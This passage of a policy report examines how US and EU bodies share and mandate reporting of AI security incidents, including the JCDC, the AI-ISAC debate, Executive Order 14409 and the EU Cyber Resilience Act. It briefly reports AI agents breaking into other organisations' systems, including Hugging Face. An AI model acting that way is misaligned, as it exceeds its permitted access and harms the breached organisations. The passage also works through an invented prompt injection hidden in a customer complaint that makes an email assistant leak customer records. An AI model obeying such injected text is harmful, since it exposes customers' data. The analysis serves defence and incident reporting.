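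OpenAI and other AI developers often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report from November 2026. The companies may have warned others privately in the meantime, but after such a delay, most indicators would be useless to anyone who had to rely on public disclosure.

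### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 so that companies, US agencies and foreign partners could plan for attacks together and exchange information during them. Companies join voluntarily. In 2024 the collaborative held two tabletop exercises on AI, in which participants talked through how they would respond to an invented incident. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June. Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the second in San Francisco in September, with a scenario set in the financial industry. According to CISA's page on the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aim was to find out what information people would need in an AI incident beyond what they need in a conventional one, and how government and industry should work together on an AI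 incident.

CISA turned the lessons into the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it published on 14 January 2025. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share information with CISA. In ordinary times, they can report suspicious activity and new methods of attack as they notice them. When an incident occurs or someone finds a vulnerability, they can work through a checklist of details about the system, the attack and the response.

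CISA can check the information against other reports, pass it to other agencies and partners, warn likely victims, and use it in public advisories. How far it may pass the details on depends on a label that the sender chooses. The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
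| RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| AMBER | Those people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share the information more widely has to ask the sender. The protocol has no legal force of its own, so it works only among people who expect to deal with each other again. It restricts who sees the information but not how they use it.

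The collaborative is still in use. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense* reports that in May 2026 acting CISA director Nick Andersen named it as one of the partnerships through which the agency wants to coordinate more closely with industry. He also planned a new working group in which agencies and infrastructure operators would write joint action plans, partly to help them recover quickly, because some attacks will always succeed.

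### Reporting an attack on the email assistant

The company with the email assistant is probably too small to be a partner in the collaborative, but it can still use the checklist as a guide to what CISA or an ISAC would want to know. The table groups the main items and fills them in for an invented attack:

| What to report | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| What happened, and how the company noticed | The assistant sent 212 customer records to an outside address; an employee found the message in the log the next morning |
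| The affected system | A fine-tuned, 4-bit copy of a named open-weight model on the company's own servers, with version 3.1 of the ticket connector |
| The attacker's method | An instruction inside a delivery complaint, after text that imitated the start of a new request; two of 14 emails worked |
| Indicators | Three sending addresses, the receiving address and the times |
| The damage | Names, phone numbers and order histories leaked; no sign that anyone changed a record |
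| The response so far | Sending tool switched off, connector's credentials replaced, affected customers told |
| Limits on sharing | AMBER+STRICT for the full account, GREEN for the method and indicators |

A report on an ordinary break-in would not include several of these entries. The name of the base model matters because other companies may have built assistants on the same model, and the number of attempts matters because an injection that fails once may work the next time. The company can supply these details only if it recorded the assistant's inputs and knows which quantized copy it is running.

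If the company splits the report under two labels, CISA can warn others without revealing the victim. CISA could do little with a report marked entirely RED until the company agreed to wider sharing, while the attacker could read one marked entirely CLEAR and would know to change addresses. The company should leave out the leaked records and any employ­ees' emails unrelated to the attack.

CISA could use this report to look for the same receiving address in other reports and to tell the base model's developer about the imitation of a new request. The connector's missing check belongs in a separate vulnerability report to the connector's developers. A warning to other companies can go out the same day, while a fix may take weeks.

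### The dispute over an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called for a new centre, the AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. The centre would help AI companies exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert power companies, hospitals and others.

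The IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre for sharing threat information, thinks a separate centre for AI threats is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing and custom malware don't have their own centres. An existing centre looks at all the threats to its members together and can tell them which matter most. The IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, the centres exchange information through a national council, and the government has trusted channels for sending them sensitive intelligence, so officials can already share any information they have about AI threats.

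The IT-ISAC could lose members and influence to a new centre, but its argument is strong for attacks carried out with AI. A bank needs to block a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and the financial industry's centre knows the bank's systems best. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems. If a developer discovers a new way to extract model weights from a cluster, or a new kind of prompt injection, that information matters to other developers and to companies in every industry that use their models. A centre for a single industry may not have enough specialists to assess it.

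Officials have also worried about duplication. At an industry event on 3 February 2026, Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that the government did not want to build something too similar to what companies already had. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him describing the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he also wanted to get the centre right so that industry would not later create its own parallel group.

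Since then, industries have kept using their own centres. Eight large US communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, founded one in May 2026, partly in response to threats that use AI (McCann, 2026, *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*). In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the centre for state and local governments to explore how AI could improve those governments' defences. Both cases support the IT-ISAC's view, but they are mainly about defending against AI-assisted attackers or using AI for defence. Neither would give AI developers a place to compare attacks on their models.

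Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes an August report recommending that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector in its own right, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. AI companies would then qualify for a range of federal services, and an ISAC for them would fit the usual pattern of organising ISACs by industry.

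By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government's AI-ISAC had opened. Some of the discussion had moved to a White House task force on AI, which has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). At its meeting on 12 November, members discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Public accounts of the task force do not mention CISA. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, cites experts who think CISA's absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. The absence also makes it less clear who would run an AI-ISAC if the White House approved one.

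A private body already uses the name AI-ISAC. In October 2025, AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a centre based at an association of information-sharing organisations in Florida, and invited people to join and attend a free webinar. An earlier episode of the podcast Redefining CyberSecurity had already introduced a "newly-formed" AI-ISAC under a different director. The announcement mentions uniting government and industry, but this is not the centre in the Action Plan. A company that receives an invitation from "the AI-ISAC" should check who runs it before sending details of an attack.

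### The 2015 law and its limits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency CISA, which did not yet exist under that name. It lets companies monitor their own systems for threats and share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and the government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections:

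- Companies that exchange such information with each other are exempt from liability under antitrust law for doing so.
- They have protection from lawsuits over monitoring their systems and sharing what they find.
- Freedom-of-information requests can't be used to obtain what they gave the government.
- Sharing doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.

The law firm adds that federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes. The Act itself makes some exceptions, such as to prevent deaths or prosecute espionage. It also requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

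"Indicator" has a broad legal meaning that includes attackers' methods and vulnerabilities. Most of the company's report on the email attack would qualify because the attacker breached the confidentiality of customer records. Other attacks on AI are less certain to qualify. The Act's definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, which could include jailbreaking a chatbot for fun.

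Distillation falls somewhere in between. The Chinese companies named in the September 2026 advisory allegedly used fraudulent accounts, which is more than a breach of the terms of service. But the antitrust exemption doesn't permit competitors to exchange customer lists or organise a boycott. Two AI developers could probably tell each other how distillers hide their requests. They would need legal advice before sharing the names of customers they suspect of distillation, although the names might be more useful than the methods.

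The Act's original ten-year term ran out at the end of September 2025, during a budget dispute that shut down much of the government. Congress restored it on 12 November, let it lapse again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and then renewed it until September with retroactive effect. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, as the main obstacle to a long-term bipartisan renewal. He wants changes to address concerns about free speech.

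The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the bill would also define AI in the law, address AI used purely for cybersecurity, and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress to keep these provisions, but the Senate had voted in July against starting debate on its own version.

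On 3 December, Senate leaders began preparing one large bill that would fund the government and possibly include the defence legislation. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that negotiations were continuing and that government funding also ends on 11 December. Companies could therefore be sure the Act would stay in force for about another week. If the Act lapses, sharing will still be legal in many cases, but each company's lawyers will have to work out which ones.

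### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Companies and officials also need to discuss threats in private. US law generally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their records, which is unsuitable for discussing how someone could attack a power station. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) was exempt from those rules. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains that councils for each industry and matching councils of officials used CIPAC to exchange information and agree on recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled CIPAC in March 2025.

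The replacement arrived on 1 July 2026 as the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). According to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), which summarises the official notice, ANCHOR-CI has sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director. Its initial term is two years, which the secretary can extend, according to Edwards's *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (2026).

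Andersen had said in February that CIPAC's founding documents did not explicitly mention cybersecurity, and that some operators had no clear place in CIPAC. CISA wanted the new framework to include those operators and to allow working groups on particular topics. AI developers could benefit from both changes, since AI is not one of the recognised critical infrastructure sectors.

The new councils allow companies to meet in private but don't protect them from lawsuits over what they say there. The 2015 Act protects the sharing of indicators and defensive measures, but useful discussions often cover more than these. An AI developer might admit that it has postponed a security upgrade for its training cluster, or that too many researchers can copy the weights. These admissions describe the company's own failings, so they might not count as indicators or defensive measures. If the Act expires,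 companies will lose its protection even for the indicators they exchange at a meeting.

Officials seem to recognise the problem. In November, the AI task force discussed how infrastructure operators could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no decision, according to CNA. Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* raises a similar question about liability and confidentiality for companies that join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Broader legal protection would encourage companies to report more candidly, but it could also protect a negligent company from lawsuits by customers it harmed. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting the report itself while letting customers sue on other evidence.

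### What the other forums exchange

Several bodies outside government also handle AI security information. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers, and MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, works on how governments record AI incidents. Only some of these bodies circulate news of current attacks:

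| Forum | Members | What they exchange | Main results on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model abilities, in private | An information-sharing agreement among its members in 2025 |
| Coalition for Secure AI | AI, cloud and security companies | Methods and good practice | Guides to model signing and to responding to AI incidents |
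| FIRST | Incident response teams from many countries | Threat information and experience of handling incidents | A working group on AI security |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Companies that contribute to the project | Anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems | Works alongside ATLAS, a public catalogue of attackers' methods with real cases |
| OECD | Governments | Information about AI incidents, many of them without an attacker | A common framework for reporting incidents |

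The Frontier Model Forum's members probably have the best view of new attacks on leading models, but outsiders can't tell how much they share or how quickly. The company with the email assistant can't join because it doesn't develop such models. If a member discovered a new injection technique, the company might hear of it only when someone published it. MITRE's catalogue is more useful to such a company because anyone can read it, although MITRE publishes each case too late to stop the attack it describes.

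The number of bodies working on AI security has become a problem in itself. Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) reports that several of them launched another in May 2026 to make guidance clearer and more consistent. Its members include NIST, the Coalition for Secure AI and two OWASP projects. They intend to coordinate only guidance, so a company that has just been attacked would still have to decide whom to call. For most companies the best choice is the ISAC for their industry, which can pass the details on.

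### Does sharing prevent harm?

Supporters of the 2015 Act often point to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) argues that the Act strengthened the response. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the intruders, and information went to 80 other countries where the group had targeted networks. This is evidence that sharing helped people respond, but only after the intruders were inside, and it doesn't show how much the companies would have shared without the Act.

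Anderson gave the panel a smaller example from 2012, when hackers linked to Iran flooded American banks with traffic and hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as a large one. Other members of the financial centre sent staff to get it operating again. The help mattered to the bank, but it was mostly labour rather than threat information.

The law lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, leaving companies without its protections. The effect on actual sharing seems to have been limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). The protections may matter less than industry claims, or companies may have expected Congress to restore them soon and kept sharing under existing agreements. A permanent expiry could have a larger effect, so the lapse doesn't establish how much the protections matter.

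The strongest reason to expect a benefit from sharing is that one victim's warning can protect companies the attacker hasn't yet reached. Suppose an attacker sends the same injection to 100 companies, five a day, and the first victim's warning lets the rest block it from the end of day four. Twenty companies have received the attack by then, and the other 80 can avoid it. If the attacker uses AI agents to reach all 100 within an hour, the same warning protects nobody from the first wave, though it may help them find the damage. The value of sharing therefore depends heavily on speed, which is an argument for the real-time exchange in the House bill. But Lindemoen fears that faster automated sharing will produce noise, and a false warning that made 100 companies switch off their assistants would also do harm.

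None of these cases shows that a shared warning stopped an attack on an AI system. Such successes are hard to identify because a company that blocks a hostile email may never learn what the email would have done. CISA and the ISACs could still measure how long a warning takes to reach members, how many members act on it, and how many later find the same attacker in their logs. They could publish those figures without naming victims.

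## National cyber offices: advice, early access to models and legal duties

Companies share threat information voluntarily, and much of what governments do about AI security also depends on companies' consent. An agency can publish advice, which anyone may ignore, or negotiate early access to a model on terms the developer accepts. Legislators can also impose legal duties, with penalties for breaching them.

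Advice is the most useful of the three to the company with the email assistant, because it is free and covers systems of any size, but no agency checks whether anyone follows it. Early access lets officials learn what a model can do before criminals can use it, though only a handful of developers have models worth testing this way, and either side can end the arrangement. Legal duties bind even companies that would rather not cooperate, but they can take years to write and cover only situations that legislators anticipated.

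### The offices and their powers

| Office | Main role in AI security | Can it compel a private AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| US National Cyber Director | Coordinates policy across departments | No |
| CISA | Advises companies, coordinates disclosure, orders civilian federal agencies to fix flaws | Generally no |
| NSA | Judges how dangerous a model's hacking ability is, using a classified benchmark | No |
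| US Treasury | Runs Gold Eagle and helped to design the early-access framework | Not as part of this work |
| Commerce Department's AI centre | Runs unclassified tests by agreement with developers | No |
| Commerce Department's export control office | Decides who may export sensitive technology | Yes |
| UK NCSC | Publishes advice and helps victims of attacks | No |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests leading models by agreement with developers | No |

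The Biden administration founded the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial models. The centre looks for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and for backdoors in foreign models.

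In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the centre access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 and have since renegotiated them. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. No law establishes the centre, so a future administration could close it.

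In Britain, AISI tests models and the NCSC advises the organisations that have to defend against them. They work together, as they did on the Zero Energy network. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes AISI's testing as voluntary, like the American arrangement, but as a more established part of government.

### The terms of Executive Order 14409

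President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 30 days to set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It gave them 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access. The framework was to work like this:

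1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. The threshold depends on the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, mainly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.
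4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the public release, when a power company or a bank would be using the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. Organisations often take more than a month to install even urgent patches, so a gap of a week or two would help only the fastest.

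Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't run it in advance and must either ask or guess whether its model will be covered. Levi and colleagues advise developers to start assessing their models' cyber abilities themselves and to make sure they have staff with security clearances.

The order also has a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a scheme by order anyway without a statute. The clause stops agencies from using this section to require a licence, but not from using powers they have under other laws.

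### Interventions in June and July 2026

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used such a power to apply export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone. The company then worked with officials on the models' security. By the end of the month, Mythos 5 was available again to a limited group, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

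OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model to a small group, about 20 partners according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. The administration approved a general release on 8 July and OpenAI went ahead the next day, so the restriction delayed the release by about two weeks. On 21 July, Google announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

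All this happened before the framework existed. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, who called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models could be released. He blamed a lack of preparation, including a failure to hire the experts needed for such decisions.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. Under the order, only the benchmark and the threshold have to be classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official explaining that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft in July.

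Officials presented the final version to companies on 4 August and didn't let them photograph or scan it, so what outsiders know comes from people describing it from memory. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from the day of the meeting:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
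- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review. They asked for models as close to release as possible.

Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a serious restriction, because laboratories use their unreleased models in their own work. The word might instead refer to government employees.

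The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds. The government could restrict Mythos 5 after its release because Anthropic ran the model on machines it controlled. Nobody can do that with published weights, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the meeting they were considering an extension to open-weight models. Some open-weight developers are also unhappy about being left out, and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models if these seemed to have the government's approval.

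In September, a later Axios report, also called *Scoop* (2026), found that the framework contained no process for reporting incidents publicly. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether developers may also share them with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI because it depends on American companies for most of the models it tests.

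### Who takes part

There is no public list of participants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft all attended the August meeting, and Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. OpenAI has since confirmed that it used the framework, which needs to cover models with hacking ability like Astra's to be of much use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had reviewed Astra before release and called the process productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

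The framework leaves gaps because many companies with less advanced models will probably never submit one. Chinese developers have no reason to, since participants mostly get the US government's goodwill in return. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for open Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

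The administration added a separate agreement on 29 September, after several laboratories disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a one-page accord, which the president described as self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that each company promised internal controls on what its models can access, an internal team to check them, and outside audits. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies are to hire an auditor by the end of December and will "aim to" have a committee of independent directors review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

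### Binding rules in the European Union

Europe relies much more on law. The Cyber Resilience Act is the rule most likely to affect an ordinary software supplier. It covers software and connected hardware that companies put on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

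Suppose a firm sells the email assistant's ticket connector and learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in the connector. The firm must send an early warning within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The first two deadlines are the same for a severe incident that affects a product's security, such as a break-in at the firm that lets someone tamper with its updates. For these incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

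The Act has no exemption for AI. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a prompt injection that makes a commercial assistant leak records would probably count. A researcher's demonstration wouldn't start the clock, because the duty requires reliable evidence that someone malicious has exploited the flaw. Several kinds of AI system fall partly or wholly outside:

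- The email assistant itself, because the company built it for its own staff and doesn't sell it.
- A chatbot that people use only through a website. The Act covers online services mainly when a product needs them in order to work, as a phone app might.
- Open-weight models that someone publishes for free outside any commercial activity. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers is in a less certain position.

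The Act's other duties, such as secure default settings and security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act sets a security rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. Article 15 requires them to resist attempts to change their behaviour, and names data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Very few other laws mention the attacks in NIST's catalogue. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments this year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An assistant that sorts support tickets isn't high-risk, but it could be if the company also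 used it to rank job applications.

Different articles cover the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 their developers have had to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The safety and security chapter of a July 2025 code of practice gives the details. A developer that signs the code must state which attackers its defences should withstand, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's SL3. The developer must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

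Developers must meet the duties in the Act whether or not they sign the code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show its compliance in some other way. The code also lets each developer write its own security goal, so even when a company meets its goal, the Commission's staff will have to judge whether that goal was too easy.

### Binding rules in the United States

No federal law sets general security requirements for AI developers. The government influences their security mainly through its own purchasing. Defence contractors that hold certain sensitive information already have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directed the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insiders, tampering and theft, and to write it into its procurement rules. The framework binds a contractor only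 once it appears in both those rules and the contract, and it creates no duty for developers that don't sell to the Pentagon.

California and New York have gone further for the largest developers:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Vulnerabilities under attack; severe security incidents | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
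| EU code for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| US defence procurement rules | Contractors with certain sensitive information | Cyber incidents affecting that information | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
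| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |

The laws' definitions matter more than their deadlines. Under California's law, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Until someone is hurt or killed, the developer has no duty under that heading to report a theft, however dangerous the model is. This condition helps explain why Axios found in September that state laws didn't cover what happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

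California requires large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights. Investors, customers and prosecutors can compare what a company promised with its actual practices only if those practices become known.

### The case for voluntary cooperation

The clearest advantage of agreements over legislation is speed. American agencies designed the framework in 60 days, and CAISI added three large developers by agreement in May. EU legislators adopted Article 15 in 2024, but it won't bind most high-risk systems until the end of 2027. Since 2024, AI models have gone from struggling with simple hacking exercises to taking control of a hardened network.

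Cooperation also depends on candour, and a developer that shows officials an unreleased model will probably reveal more of its weaknesses to people who can't fine it. Each side has knowledge the other lacks, since the NSA knows what foreign intelligence services can already do and the developer knows how its model behaves. Altman expects contact with institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere to become more important as models improve.

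Critics say the American arrangement isn't voluntary. *What Should Be Done*, a June essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a de facto preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion from the other side of American politics, arguing that OpenAI could hardly refuse a request two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's models off the market. The Center also imagines officials secretly naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. Levi and colleagues mention a milder pressure, which is that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts.

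This is a strong objection to what happened in June but a weaker one to voluntary testing itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements for nearly two years before anyone used export controls against a model. Any government will also keep some emergency power over dangerous technology, and companies will always negotiate with that in mind. Officials could reduce the pressure by publishing the framework's terms, giving written reasons when they ask for a delay, and setting an expiry date for each request. None of these steps would reveal the classified threshold.

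David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, warned in June that limiting access to American models would undercut the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. His argument is stronger against long delays than against the two-week delay to GPT-5.6.

### The case for duties

The argument for legal duties starts from gaps in participation, because voluntary schemes tend to attract the companies that need them least. A company with careless security has the most to hide from an inspection, so it is the least likely to volunteer for one. The problem is less extreme in the AI industry, where all the leading American laboratories take part in at least one scheme, but they decide for themselves how much to disclose.

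Their promises are also hard to check. Under the September accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but public companies must be audited, and regulators can punish auditors who approve false accounts.

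Government evaluators also have divided loyalties. CAISI's mandate is both to find dangers in American models and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A damning report on a leading American model would give foreign regulators a good argument for regulating it. This doesn't mean the staff would soften such a report, but the public can't tell whether they do because the centre has stopped publishing its assessments.

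Mackenzie Arnold of the research organisation LawAI argues that voluntary reports have already proved insufficient, and calls for mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate. The late disclosure of the summer's break-ins supports this argument, since companies have good reason to delay reporting embarrassing incidents.

The best objection to legal duties is that legislators write rules for the technology they know, so a law from early 2025 might have specified tests that every model now passes. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, and critics have accused OpenAI and Anthropic of supporting regulation partly for that reason. A duty in American law would do little about a Chinese model that anyone can download.

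A duty to report incidents avoids most of these problems. A rule that developers must tell the regulator within 72 hours if someone steals their model weights doesn't go out of date when models improve, doesn't delay releases, and costs almost nothing to a company that has no incidents. Legislators can exempt small developers, as New York has. Mandatory tests before release are harder to defend because they need a test that stays meaningful and officials who can run it.

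Legal duties can also limit the government. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "unpredictable approach". Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a civilian regulator, told Nolan's publication that oversight shouldn't be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, also dislikes the closed-door process and expects it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. A published statute would at least address his complaint about secrecy.

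### Agencies that also attack

The NSA decides which models are covered, and it also breaks into foreign computer systems. If it tests a new model for 30 days, it may find hundreds of unknown flaws in common software before anyone else can use the model. It could report those flaws to the software's developers or keep some secret for its own operations. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, has the same two roles.

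The US and Britain each have a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. Representatives of several departments, including Commerce and the Treasury, take part in the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose stated preference is for disclosure. The US government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept secret. Britain's process also favours disclosure by default. The NCSC's chief executive chairs its oversight committee, which gives the defensive side strong influence, and an independent commissioner reviews how the process works.

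These procedures were designed to be slow and selective because skilled people used to find such flaws one at a time. A committee that can discuss 39 flaws in a year would have to rely on general rules to handle 3,000 in a month, and outsiders couldn't know which rules it had chosen. Agreements with outside parties can also keep a flaw out of the American process, and the terms on which the NSA tests unreleased models are secret.

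The executive order offers some protection by making the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and "use". The requirements on use could forbid officials from using a model to find flaws for offensive purposes, but nobody outside the framework knows whether they do. The access logs that Axios describes would help if someone independent of the NSA read them, such as the agency's inspector general or a congressional committee.

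A foreign intelligence service may steal or build a similar model within months, so a flaw that the NSA kept secret would soon endanger American companies too. This gives the agency a stronger reason to disclose flaws than it had when it could expect no one else to find them for years. But it also makes the first few months more valuable, and an agency under pressure to produce intelligence may exploit the flaw during that time. The safest rule would be to send every flaw found during a pre-release test straight to coordinated disclosure, and to require a written exception for each one held back.

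### Staff and money

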